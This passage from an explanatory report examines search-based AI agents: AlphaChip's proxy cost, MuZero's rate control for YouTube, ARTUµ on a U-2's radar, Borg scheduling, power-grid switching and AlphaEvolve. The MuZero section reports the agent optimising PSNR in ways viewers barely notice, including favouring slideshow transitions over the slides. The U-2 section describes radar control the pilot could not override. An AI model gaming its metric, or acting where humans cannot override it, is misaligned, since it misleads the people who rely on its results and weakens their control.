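Goldie and colleagues answered that the 2023 correlations were weak but positive, and that machine learning often succeeds with a weakly correlated target. But with only 15 layouts, unrelated rankings can easily produce a coefficient of 0.2 by chance. Their stronger objection was to the choice of layouts. Cheng and colleagues included only those with a proxy cost below 0.9 (below 1.0 in the updated test), and leaving out bad layouts tends to lower a correlation. The proxy may well distinguish terrible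 layouts from decent ones, but much of the optimiser's work is choosing among decent layouts, where the proxy offers little guidance on timing.

The problem is easiest to see in the updated results for the 45-nanometre MemPool Group:

| Layout by | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | TNS (nanoseconds) | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip checkpoint | 1.108 | 112.5 | 32.1 | 2,683 |
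| Simulated annealing | 1.175 | 115.2 | 5.9 | 2,720 |
| Cadence program | 1.581 | 102.9 | 1.0 | 2,587 |
| Human experts | 1.715 | 107.6 | 11.9 | 2,640 |

AlphaChip achieved the lowest proxy cost, which it was trained to minimise. The Cadence program and the human experts did much worse by that measure, yet their layouts had shorter wires, better timing and lower power. A stronger optimiser alone would not fix this mismatch, whether it used reinforcement learning, annealing or tree search.

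Later work on other placement programs found similar gaps. Markov cites a 2024 benchmark from China that measured final chip metrics for seven methods' layouts of 20 circuits. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and other conventional optimisers. *PPAPlace* (Chen, 2026) cites recent benchmarking that found almost no correlation between half-perimeter wirelength and final timing. It also compares estimates from four stages of the design process on ten circuits. Estimates made after global routing, which plans each wire's approximate path, offered the best balance between accuracy and computation.

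How well a wirelength estimate predicts the final wirelength depends on which wires it includes. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compares four variants of a placement program on 20 circuits. Wirelength between macros alone had a correlation of −0.474 with final routed wirelength, so layouts that looked better by this measure tended to end up with longer wires. This may be because packing macros tightly leaves the standard cells in awkward places. Once the program had placed the standard cells too, the correlation rose to 0.660. AlphaChip's estimate lies between these two measures because it includes standard cells, but only in rough clusters.

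*EGGPlacer* also explains how a poor estimate can look accurate. Large circuits have more wire than small ones by any measure, so pooling raw numbers from different circuits gives a high correlation even if the estimate ranks each circuit's layouts wrongly. The figures above avoid this by comparing each layout only with others of the same circuit.

Researchers still use these estimates because the alternatives are slow. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for placement methods, notes that macro-only wirelength involves hundreds of components, while the fuller version requires placing millions. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to propose layouts, argues that final timing and power depend on every later step, so they can reflect the quality of the other software as much as that of the macro placement. Many public test circuits also lack the data needed to calculate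 them. These are good reasons to use wirelength for a first comparison of methods, but a claim that a method produces better chips still needs the final metrics.

### What outsiders can conclude

On public designs, the evidence is against AlphaChip. Annealing usually produces shorter wires with a small fraction of the computing, and a commercial program generally produces shorter wires than both. AlphaChip and annealing are close on timing. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results from outside Google. Goldie and colleagues say a second team within Google reproduced them before releasing the code.

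These findings don't show that AlphaChip's layouts made Google's chips worse. AlphaChip may suit TPU blocks better than public designs, especially if Google can pre-train it on earlier versions of the same block. Markov points out that the 2022 Google paper found better layouts only with this kind of pre-training, while pre-training on varied blocks just saved time. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for Ariane. Google's checkpoint, trained on varied blocks, did better than one they had trained on altered copies of Ariane.

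The use of reinforcement learning in 57 blocks also does not show that it was necessary. It suggests that Google's engineers preferred these layouts to the alternatives they had, which may not have included a strong annealing program. The Google researchers who ran such a program on TPU blocks reported that it beat reinforcement learning, and Google rejects their results. Both sides had access to the private designs, but nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison. Google could let others do so by releasing a modern TPU block. The San Diego group's annealing code is public and needs only one server overnight, so Google could also run it on its own blocks and publish the percentage differences in final wirelength, timing and power.

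## How does MuZero control video compression?

In February 2022, DeepMind announced that an agent trained with MuZero was choosing compression settings for some of YouTube's videos and had cut their bitrate by an average of 4%. The agent works inside the encoder, the program that compresses a video, and the encoder applies each choice before the agent makes the next one. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip, by contrast, each produce a finished result for people to use later.

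### Why compression needs planning

An encoder saves space mainly by predicting each frame from frames it has already encoded. It then stores only the difference, which it rounds to save more bits. The *quantization parameter* (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, sets how coarse the rounding is. A low QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. *Rate control* means choosing a QP for every frame so that the video looks as good as possible while its average bitrate stays within a target.

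Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, describe DeepMind's agent, MuZero-RC. They measured quality during training as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixel values. Halving it raises PSNR by about 3 decibels.

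Suppose the first half of a clip shows someone sitting still and the second half shows fast action. The encoder has 20 units of bits for the whole clip. As a simplification, say the error in the still half is 20 divided by the units used there, and the error in the moving half is 180 divided by the units used there.

| Bits (still, moving) | Error (still, moving) | Average error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
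| 15, 5 | 1.3, 36 | 18.7 | 35.4 |
| 10, 10 | 2, 18 | 10 | 38.1 |
| 5, 15 | 4, 12 | 8 | 39.1 |

The last split is the best possible one here, but it requires the encoder to give the opening slightly lower quality so that enough bits remain for the action. If the encoder uses too many bits at the start, it can't recover them later.

Frames also affect each other, because extra bits given to one frame can improve later frames that refer to it. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, note that a five-second video of 150 frames has 256^150 possible sequences of settings, or about 10^361. They ran a separate trial-and-error search on each of 1,600 videos and saved an average of 13% compared with libvpx, the open-source encoder for YouTube's widely used VP9 format, which gave a rough idea of how much improvement was possible.

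### What MuZero-RC observes and learns

The ordinary version of libvpx goes through a video twice. The first pass collects statistics, such as how much movement each frame contains and how hard it is to predict. The second pass chooses the settings and encodes the frames. MuZero-RC takes over the choice of QP in the second pass. An episode is one complete encoding, and a move is the QP for the next frame. Before each move, the agent receives:

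- the first-pass statistics for the whole video
- the QP, size and PSNR of every frame encoded so far
- the position and type of the next frame
- the video's duration, the target bitrate and the fraction of it already used.

The agent doesn't receive the pictures themselves.

MuZero-RC has the same three networks as the original MuZero, with a hidden state of 512 numbers and a policy that covers all 256 QPs. Its prediction network also predicts the last frame's size and PSNR, and the bitrate and PSNR of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra training targets crucial for learning how the encoder behaves.

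During training, the agent runs 200 search simulations before choosing each QP, using a learned model so that the search needs no trial encodings. The encoder always gives the same result for the same settings, so in principle the search could use it as a perfect simulator, as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. But Mao and colleagues measured more than 300 milliseconds to encode a frame. At that speed, 200 simulations would take a minute per frame, or two and a half hours for a 150-frame clip.

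The agent trained on 20,000 480p video clips, each three to seven seconds long, with five target bitrates from 256 to 768 kilobits per second (kbps). Training took 15 hours on six TPUs and 3,000 processor cores, and the agent encoded 400 million frames in that time. If the average clip had 150 frames, the agent encoded each clip about 27 times at each target bitrate.

### Competing with its own past results

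A PSNR of 38 may be poor for a still scene and excellent for a football match, so PSNR alone is a poor measure of how well the agent did. Mandhane and colleagues therefore used *self-competition*, which scores each encoding against the agent's own earlier attempts at the same clip and target bitrate. For each clip and target, the program keeps moving averages of the PSNR and the overshoot (the actual bitrate minus the target). The published pseudocode gives the newest attempt 90% of the weight, so the agent competes mostly with its last few tries.

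The agent receives this return at the end of the episode:

Return = sgn(P − P̄)·[O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

P and O are the new PSNR and overshoot, and P̄ and Ō are their moving averages. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With a target of 512 kbps, three cases could look like this:

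| Case | Average overshoot and PSNR | New overshoot and PSNR | Quality term | Overshoot term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target met before and now, better quality | −6 kbps, 38.0 dB | −2 kbps, 38.3 dB | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Target newly broken | −6 kbps, 38.0 dB | +9 kbps, 38.9 dB | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Overshoot reduced but still positive | +30 kbps, 38.6 dB | +12 kbps, 38.1 dB | 0 | +1 | +1 |

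In the second case, the agent loses even though the picture improved. In the third, it wins with a worse picture and a bitrate that is still too high. Quality counts only when both the new attempt and the average meet the bitrate target, so the agent learns to meet the target first and then improve the picture.

The method has to encode every clip several times at every target before the averages become useful, so computation grows with the size of the training set. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a network could eventually predict the averages instead.

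### Why one penalty weight failed

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty from the quality score, for example PSNR − λ × overshoot, but the weight λ is hard to choose. On the training clips, an extra 1 kbps raised PSNR by roughly 0.005 decibels on average. With λ = 0.005, exceeding the target bitrate gains nothing on a typical clip, but it still increases the score on a clip where 1 kbps adds 0.01 decibels. A much larger weight would prevent that, but the agent can't predict frame sizes exactly, so it might then leave much of the bitrate unused to be safe.

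Mandhane and colleagues concluded that no single weight suits every video and target. They tested MuZero with a Lagrangian method, a standard technique that adjusts the weight during training. They got a stable version after several rounds of tuning, but it needed 256% more bitrate than libvpx for the same PSNR. It exceeded the target bitrate by more than 5% in about a quarter of cases and came within 5% of it in only 0.68% of cases.

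Poor tuning may partly explain such a bad result. Mao and colleagues used a fixed weight of λ = 0.02 in their separate searches and found that the bitrates stayed close to the target. But their search could try the same video repeatedly, whereas a trained agent has to handle a new video on the first attempt.

The best version of MuZero-RC also uses a small fixed weight, but only in self-competition, where it compares PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot instead of PSNR alone. Below the target, the overshoot is negative, so using 20 kbps less counts the same as gaining 0.1 decibels. This *augmented* agent can therefore win by saving bits when it can't improve the picture.

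### The test against libvpx

Mandhane and colleagues tested both agents on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube users' videos. They encoded each clip at nine target bitrates, four of which the agents had not trained on. For each clip, they plotted quality against bitrate and measured the average gap between an agent's curve and libvpx's. For example, if libvpx needs 500 kbps to reach 38 decibels and the agent needs 470, the agent uses 6% less bitrate at that quality.

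| Result | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bitrate saved at equal SSIM | – | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| Bitrate saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Over the target by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The contrast between 64% and 16% is less dramatic than it looks, because both figures include even the smallest overshoots. Mandhane and colleagues say small overshoots are acceptable in practice, and libvpx exceeded the target by more than 5% in only about 6% of cases. Its results also vary by test. In the 2020 experiments by Mao and colleagues, libvpx kept 99% of videos below 520 kbps when the target was 512 kbps.

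Those experiments also produced a median saving of 8.5% at equal PSNR, larger than MuZero-RC's. Mao and colleagues trained a network to imitate the settings found by their separate searches, then added a conventional feedback controller to keep the bitrate near the target. But they tested it on only 200 videos, at one target bitrate and with a slower encoder setting, so the two percentages aren't enough to tell which method is better.

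Individual clips show where MuZero-RC's savings came from. In one clip, the scene changed just before the end, when libvpx had nearly used up its bits. It encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved some bits during the first 140 frames. In another clip, MuZero-RC used more bits on a reference frame, and every frame after it improved.

Chenjie Gu, one of MuZero-RC's developers, told Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, that the agent also departed from a standard rule of thumb. Under this rule, the encoder gives many extra bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero-RC often gave the extra bits to only one of these frames.

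### What the three quality measures suggest

PSNR compares two videos pixel by pixel and treats equal errors the same wherever they appear. SSIM (structural similarity) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small areas, which is closer to what people notice. VMAF, which Netflix helped develop, is trained on viewers' ratings. According to *Rate-Perception Optimized Preprocessing for Video Coding* (2023), it combines two measures of lost detail with a measure of motion to predict the score viewers would give.

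MuZero-RC's training rewarded PSNR, and its advantage is smaller on measures designed to match human vision. The augmented agent's 6.28% saving shrinks by more than two-thirds when quality is measured by VMAF. This suggests that much of the gain came from reducing errors that viewers hardly notice.

The three measures usually agree much better than this. In *Video Quality Assessment with Texture Information Fusion for Streaming Applications* (2023), VMAF had a correlation of 0.83 with PSNR and 0.88 with SSIM across a thousand videos. But a measure that separates bad results from good ones may be unreliable for judging small improvements, as with AlphaChip's proxy cost.

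VMAF isn't a perfect substitute for viewers either. In *Video compression dataset and benchmark of learning-based video-quality metrics*, Antsiferova, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2022) collected 766,362 judgements from nearly 11,000 people, who compared compressed versions of the same videos. VMAF correlated most strongly with these judgements over the whole dataset, at about 0.94, but PSNR and SSIM were also among the best on its public part. Netflix had trained VMAF only on videos in H.264, an older format than VP9. Mandhane and colleagues did not ask viewers to compare MuZero-RC's videos with libvpx's, which would have been the most direct test.

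They suggest that future agents could train on VMAF instead of PSNR. That might help, but VMAF could mislead an agent too. Several encoders already have settings that raise their PSNR, SSIM or VMAF scores, and *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021) warns that tuning for a score may make the picture look worse. In one comparison with human viewers, however, a setting that raised SSIM also improved the visible quality.

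YouTube's engineers found one clear mismatch in slideshow videos. Viewers care about the slides, but Gu told Kahn that the agent often gave more bits to the brief transitions between them and too few to the slides. Transitions change quickly and are hard to predict, like the moving half of the earlier example, so giving them more bits can reduce the total error. The engineers fixed the problem with hand-written rules for slideshows.

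### No search during encoding

For each frame, the agent that achieved these results took the QP with the highest probability under the policy network, without searching ahead. Mandhane and colleagues dropped the search because rate control has to be fast. Mao and colleagues had found that their network took 15 milliseconds per decision. If each of 200 simulations took that long, the search would add three seconds per frame, about ten times as long as encoding takes.

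The deployed agent therefore used only the policy, and the search and the dynamics network mattered only during training. Mandhane and colleagues published no results for the agent with search, so it is unknown how much quality was lost by dropping it. They also didn't train a comparison agent without search, so it is unclear how much of the saving depended on MuZero rather than on self-competition or the networks.

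DeepMind did not say whether the version on YouTube searches, but it would face the same time limit.

### Use on YouTube since 2022

The 4% saving is an average over what DeepMind called a "large, diverse set of videos", and DeepMind did not say which quality measure it used. It is also unclear how widely the agent was deployed. DeepMind wrote that it handled a portion of YouTube's live traffic, while Anton Zhernov, one of the agent's developers, told Kahn that it was used on most of the site's videos.

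In June 2023, Google DeepMind reported that it had extended MuZero to decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. It said this saved more bitrate but gave no figure. Google DeepMind's *YouTube* (2023), published four days later, repeated the 4% figure as the result "at launch". There seems to be no public figure for the agent's use since then.

Google or anyone else could still connect such an agent to the encoder. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, a file from a recent version of libvpx, lets an outside program choose the QP, the grouping of frames and the reference frames. The program can also leave the QP to libvpx. The Alliance for Open Media's *Add APIs to allow external rate control* (2025) adds a similar connection to an encoder for AV1, a newer format. Neither source mentions MuZero, so neither shows that anyone has done this.

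YouTube has been moving to newer formats than VP9. *AV1/AVM development at Google* (Chong, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's work on AV1 and its successor, AV2. It mentions machine learning for other parts of the encoder, but not MuZero. AV2 should reach YouTube in early 2027 and compress video about 30% better than AV1, according to *YouTube's next big upgrade could make videos use 30% less data* (Mirchandani, 2026). MuZero-RC's method doesn't depend on VP9, but its networks learned how a VP9 encoder behaves, so Google would probably have to retrain them for AV1 or AV2.

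## Where else have such agents been given control of running systems?

YouTube's encoder is the best-documented case of a MuZero-style agent in regular use. The other published cases are one flight of an American spy plane, trials on Google's data-centre scheduler, and simulated power grids. DeepMind's learned controllers for data-centre cooling and fusion plasma have also run on real equipment, but they did not use MuZero-style search.

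### The radar of a U-2

On December 15, 2020, a program called ARTUµ controlled the radar of a high-altitude U-2 spy plane on a training mission at Beale Air Force Base in California. The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* called this the first time AI had flown as a "working aircrew member" on a military aircraft.

The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a research group at the base, built ARTUµ by training MuZero on a new game. Kahn's *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (2020) reports that the program scored points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the U-2. It trained in more than half a million simulated runs. According to Air Combat Command's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks*, a small team under Major Ray Tierney developed the program, and the project began with a challenge that Will Roper, then the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, had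 set two months earlier.

The flight took place during a simulated missile strike, with another computer program playing the enemy. The pilot, a major with the call sign "Vudu", flew the plane and watched for hostile aircraft. ARTUµ took over the radar after takeoff and looked for missile launchers. Both needed the radar, so someone had to decide how to split its time between finding launchers and protecting the plane.

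ARTUµ made that decision, and the pilot could not override it. In a *Popular Mechanics* article quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), Roper compared the plane's software to a "breaker box for code". The software gave ARTUµ complete control of the radar and blocked its access to other subsystems, and operators could change these permissions for another mission. The Air Force also made ARTUµ responsible for "tactical navigation". Since the pilot was flying the plane and Roper mentions access only to the radar, this may have meant advising the pilot on where to go.

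Roper also called ARTUµ the "mission commander", which overstates its role. The War Zone quotes the pilot as calling that role "very narrow" and saying "I was still very much the pilot in command". The two descriptions are compatible if ARTUµ had final authority over the radar only. But a pilot who can't take back control of the radar can't use it to look for an approaching fighter, so on a real mission a bad decision about the radar could have led to the loss of the plane.

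It is unclear how realistic this conflict was. DiMascio, in *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman*, identifies the radar as Raytheon's Advanced Synthetic Aperture Radar System, which produces images from the side of the aircraft. The War Zone points out that U-2s don't normally carry a radar for finding other aircraft, although recent versions of the Raytheon system might be able to find them.

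The designers deliberately left out an override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", according to Air Force spokesman Josh Benedetti. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that this explanation was disingenuous. His main objection was that the reconnaissance in the exercise helped select targets for a missile strike, so letting the software direct the strike itself would be only a small further step. Roper wrote that the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could too easily trick the AI.

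A DeepMind spokeswoman told Kahn that the company had neither helped the Air Force nor licensed technology to it, and had learned about the project from the press. DeepMind had previously said that it would not work on offensive military applications, and it had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. But it had published the MuZero algorithm in 2019, so a small team could build the system without its help.

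The flight was a trial, and the Air Force released little information for judging the result. It reported that the pilot and ARTUµ had achieved the mission's objectives, but not how many launchers ARTUµ found or how well a person or a simple rule would have done in its place. It also didn't say what data ARTUµ received, or whether ARTUµ searched ahead during the flight or used only its trained policy network.

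### Google's data-centre scheduler

Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The task resembles the earlier example of packing four jobs onto two machines, except that new jobs keep arriving. Borg relies on handwritten rules, and Google DeepMind explained in 2023 that one set of rules can't suit every mixture of jobs. Its researchers trained AlphaZero to recognise patterns in the incoming jobs and make decisions with good long-term results. In "experimental trials", AlphaZero reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%.

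That figure is hard to interpret. "Up to" describes the best case, and Google DeepMind gave no average. It also didn't define "underused" or say how much hardware was underused at first. If 10% of the machines were underused, a 19% reduction would bring that down to 8.1% and free about 2% of all the machines. If 30% were underused, it would free almost 6%.

Google DeepMind also didn't report how the jobs themselves were affected. A scheduler can always leave less hardware idle by packing machines more tightly, but then a machine has less room when one of its jobs suddenly needs more memory or processing power. Without figures for delayed or failed jobs, nobody outside Google can tell whether the saving made either more common.

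The trials may have involved live machines or a simulation of past workloads. The description of AlphaZero as "creating individual rules" leaves open whether it placed each job itself or produced rules for Borg to follow. Google DeepMind did not mention whether the program searched while jobs were waiting, whether engineers could overrule it, or whether it ever went into regular service. (AlphaEvolve later wrote a scheduling rule for Borg, which works without a search agent.)

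### Relieving an overloaded power line

The work on power grids is much better documented. Electricity spreads over all the available paths, with more of it taking the easier ones, so grid operators can't choose which line it goes down. One line can overload while others have spare capacity. The usual remedy is *redispatching*, which means paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion for 2024.

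Operators can sometimes avoid this cost by changing the connections inside a substation, where lines meet. Suppose two lines each bring 60 megawatts into a substation, and lines C and D carry the power away. When all four lines connect to the same busbar (a thick metal conductor), 80 megawatts leave through C and 40 through D because C is the easier path. If C can carry only 70, it is overloaded. Operators can fix this by using separate busbars to connect one incoming line only to C and the other only to D, so that C and D carry 60 each.

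This example assumes that the incoming flows stay the same. In a real grid they change too, and relieving one line may overload another far away. Operators therefore check each change with a load-flow calculation, which works out the power on every line. They have used software for this calculation for decades, so a search agent has a ready-made simulator.

### AlphaZero on a simulated grid

In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues at enliteAI, a company in Vienna, trained an agent to choose these changes. They used Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Their simulated grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and each episode covers a week in five-minute steps. A line that stays over its limit for more than a few steps disconnects automatically. Its power then moves to other lines, which may also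 overload and cause a blackout. The simulator also disconnects lines at random to imitate faults.

The agent observes the load on every line, the current connections, and both present and forecast production and demand. Each of its actions changes the connections of one line or one substation. There are 72,958 such actions, which was too many for the researchers' 64 processor cores and one graphics processor. They therefore kept only the 2,000 that a brute-force search had chosen most often. The agent acts only when the load on some line exceeds 98% of its limit. Otherwise, a fixed routine gradually restores the grid's normal connections.

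The reward at each step is

r = e^(−u − 0.5·n)

where n is the number of lines out of service because of overloads or the agent's own actions. If no line is over its limit, u is the highest load minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Otherwise, u is the sum of (load − 0.5) over all the overloaded lines. With two lines at 110% and 120%, u is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and the reward is 0.27. If the agent can bring every load down to 90% or less by disconnecting one line, the reward rises to e^(−0.4 − 0.5), or 0.41. If it can do so without disconnecting anything, the reward is 0.67.

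Dorfer and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's value network with a simple estimate based on the current reward continuing, because a learned value network gave worse results with their limited computing power. Their search stops early once it has found enough ways back to a stable grid. The agent then picks the action that leads to the longest survival anywhere in the tree, rather than the one with the most visits.

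They tested several versions on 52 new weeks, each with ten different sets of random faults:

| Agent | Steps survived | Time per step (milliseconds) | Power redispatched or curtailed (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Redispatching and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 | 989 |
| Tries all 2,000 changes one step ahead | 61.1% | 153 | 0 |
| Policy network alone | 50.4% | 13 | 0 |
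| Tries the network's top 25 one step ahead | 65.3% | 34 | 0 |
| Full tree search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 1,714 | 0 |
| Network's top 5, combined with redispatching | 82.1% | 53 | 396 |

Curtailment means telling wind and solar plants to produce less. The full tree search looked ahead using the actual future instead of a forecast, an advantage no real operator could have. Dorfer and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit for agents that only change connections.

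The most successful agent, in the last row, used tree search only in training. When it acted, its policy network suggested five changes and the simulator tested them one step ahead, alone or with redispatching. Compared with redispatching alone, the agent kept the grid running longer and needed 60% less redispatching, which is costly. The approach also won the 2022 round of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition started by RTE.

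The policy network had clearly learned something from the search. Testing only the 25 changes it ranked highest kept the grid running longer than testing all 2,000, so some of those 25 must have helped only after several steps. But by itself the network did worse than the brute-force test of all 2,000, and much worse than ordinary redispatching.

### Keeping an operator in charge

In a demonstration by Dorfer and colleagues, the program monitors a simulated grid and starts a tree search when a line is close to its limit. It then shows the operator a ranked list of changes. The operator can test each change in a load-flow calculation, and none takes effect until the operator confirms it. Dorfer and colleagues did not propose letting the agent switch real equipment by itself.

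They write that the recommendations take less than a second, but the timing they cite is for the top-five agent. The full search averaged 1.7 seconds per step on one processor core. Either would be fast enough, since operators have between a few minutes and several hours to deal with an overload. A grid agent would therefore not have to give up search to save time, as the video agent did.

In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues had the agent write plans for the following day, which operators could review without time pressure. They added a setting that controls how strongly the agent favors switching over redispatching. At the middle setting, the agent's plans used about a fifth as much redispatching as plans without switching, and a little over half as many switching operations as plans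 that relied on switching alone. The agent's plans also left less congestion than either.

A day-ahead plan depends on the weather forecast. To see what happens when the forecast is wrong, Fuxjäger and colleagues tested plans that used only switching under altered wind power. Two tests raised or lowered all wind power by 10%, and two others raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing would have, with "potentially disastrous overflows". Redispatching, which the tests excluded, might have corrected some of these failures. The researchers concluded that there was "still a long way to a real control room".

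### How much of the result comes from learning

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, rebuilt the agent for a much smaller grid, with 14 substations and 203 possible actions. Each episode has 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Their version of the original agent survived 92.8% of the steps, slightly more than the 91.8% for a strong agent without tree search. Survival rose to 98.4% when they switched to a simpler reward of 1 for every step the grid stays in operation and 0 when it fails. They suggest that a reward based on line loads can steer the search away from changes that briefly raise a load but prevent a grid failure later. Each figure is the agent's best result during training, averaged over four runs, so all of them somewhat overstate performance.

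More surprisingly, the agent did almost as well when its search ignored the neural network's predictions and relied on the simulator alone. This version survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for the version guided by a policy network and the simple value rule, and needed less training. A version with a learned value function was so slow that Zetto and colleagues called it unattractive. They conclude that much of the "intelligence" in grid control may come from the search and knowledge of the physics rather than from what the agent learns.

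With only 203 actions, an unguided search can try a large share of the possibilities. The advantage of the top-25 agent suggests that search would probably need the network's guidance more on a grid with thousands of actions. Tree search has also not dominated the competition. Zetto and colleagues report that an agent trained with proximal policy optimization, the method behind AlphaChip, won the 2023 round on a remake of the 2022 task.

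### What grid operators use

Grid operators have begun to adopt software that looks for better ways to connect power lines, but the documented tools don't use AlphaZero- or MuZero-style agents. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, developed GridOptions for day-ahead planning. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions screens possible changes with fast load-flow calculations and covers only eight substations. Simple changes could reduce congestion on lines by 10–20%.

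As of May 2026, planners at two other European operators were testing the program that Westerbeck and colleagues describe. It uses no neural network, but makes random changes to the grid's connections and keeps a varied collection of the best results. It tests hundreds of thousands of possibilities with an approximate calculation, then checks the most promising with an exact one. On one of the two grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the exact check. An agent trained on the approximate calculation alone could easily learn to prefer changes that don't work.

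The other grid had an overload that only a combination of changes could relieve, such as splitting two substations. Look-ahead should be useful for this kind of problem, but the random search solved it too, reducing the total overload from 1,269 to 160 megawatts.

German planners in these control rooms have about 45 minutes to choose their changes and Belgian planners aim for less than 30, so the program has to finish within 15 to leave people time to review its proposals. They need to review them because the program doesn't check, among other things, whether the grid would remain stable after a sudden disturbance. People may also weigh the options differently. In one case, the best solution left an overload of 905 megawatts and required two disconnections and two split substations. Another left an overload of 918 megawatts and required only the disconnections. Westerbeck and colleagues expect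 operators to choose the second, because every extra switching action adds risk.

German operators also took part in a study of a mathematical optimisation method, *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026). On data from 71 past days, better connections reduced simulated redispatching by about 7%, far less than the 60% that Dorfer and colleagues found on their artificial grid. The grids and methods are too different for a direct comparison, but Fuxjäger and colleagues had already warned that savings might be lower in the real world. The German operators said that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort of arranging them with, for instance, power-plant staff.

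In the United States, federal regulators approved a plan in August 2026 that lets the grid operator SPP reduce congestion by changing the grid's connections (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP 'topology optimization' plan for cutting grid congestion*). A neighbouring operator, MISO, had saved nearly $100 million that year with a similar approach. This is good evidence that changing a grid's connections saves money, but not that reinforcement learning is needed to find the changes.

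Reinforcement learning may still reach control rooms through AINETUS, an open-source project to which RTE, TenneT and enliteAI contribute. LF Energy's *AINETUS* describes agents that recommend changes and explain them, while operators make the decisions. In *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) lists several kinds of learning agent but doesn't mention AlphaZero or tree search. As of February 2026, the developers planned to combine the project's parts on a computer at RTE that April and keep releasing new versions until March 2027.

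## Have language-model systems replaced game-derived search?

Language-model systems have taken over much of the work that DeepMind built AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to do. Since 2025, engineers have used general-purpose language models to propose algorithms and circuits, and ordinary programs to test them. Specialised search still has an advantage when decisions must take only milliseconds or trials require very few resources, but even then a language model can often write the search program.

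### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from a database, plus a few others for inspiration.
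2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's description of the problem.
3. Ask a language model to change the parent, usually by replacing particular lines.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator.
5. Store it in the database with its scores, so that it can become a parent later.

The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones. The evaluator can begin with easy tests and drop programs that fail them. The database keeps a variety of programs, not only the best ones, because a weaker program may contain a useful idea.

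The earlier problem of packing jobs onto two machines of size 8 shows how this could work. Suppose the program sees all the jobs in advance and may place them in any order. The evaluator tests the program on two lists of jobs and averages the share of each list's work that the program places.

| Program | Jobs 3, 3, 4, 5 | Jobs 4, 4, 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program: fullest machine with room | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
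| First change: emptier machine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second change: largest job first, then fullest machine with room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third program gets a perfect score, but it doesn't always find the best solution. Given jobs of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, it leaves out the last job, although 4 + 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 + 2 would fill both machines. A search agent would look for a new solution to each list, whereas this program applies the same rule to all of them.

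### AlphaEvolve and AlphaZero compared

| | AlphaZero-style agent | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What makes proposals | A policy network trained on this problem | A general language model |
| What it proposes | The next move | Changes to a complete program |
| What scores them | The value network during search, the rules at the end | An evaluator that runs the program |
| What improves during the run | The networks' weights | The collection of programs |
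| What people must supply for a new problem | States, actions, environment and reward, followed by new training | A description, a starting program and an evaluator |

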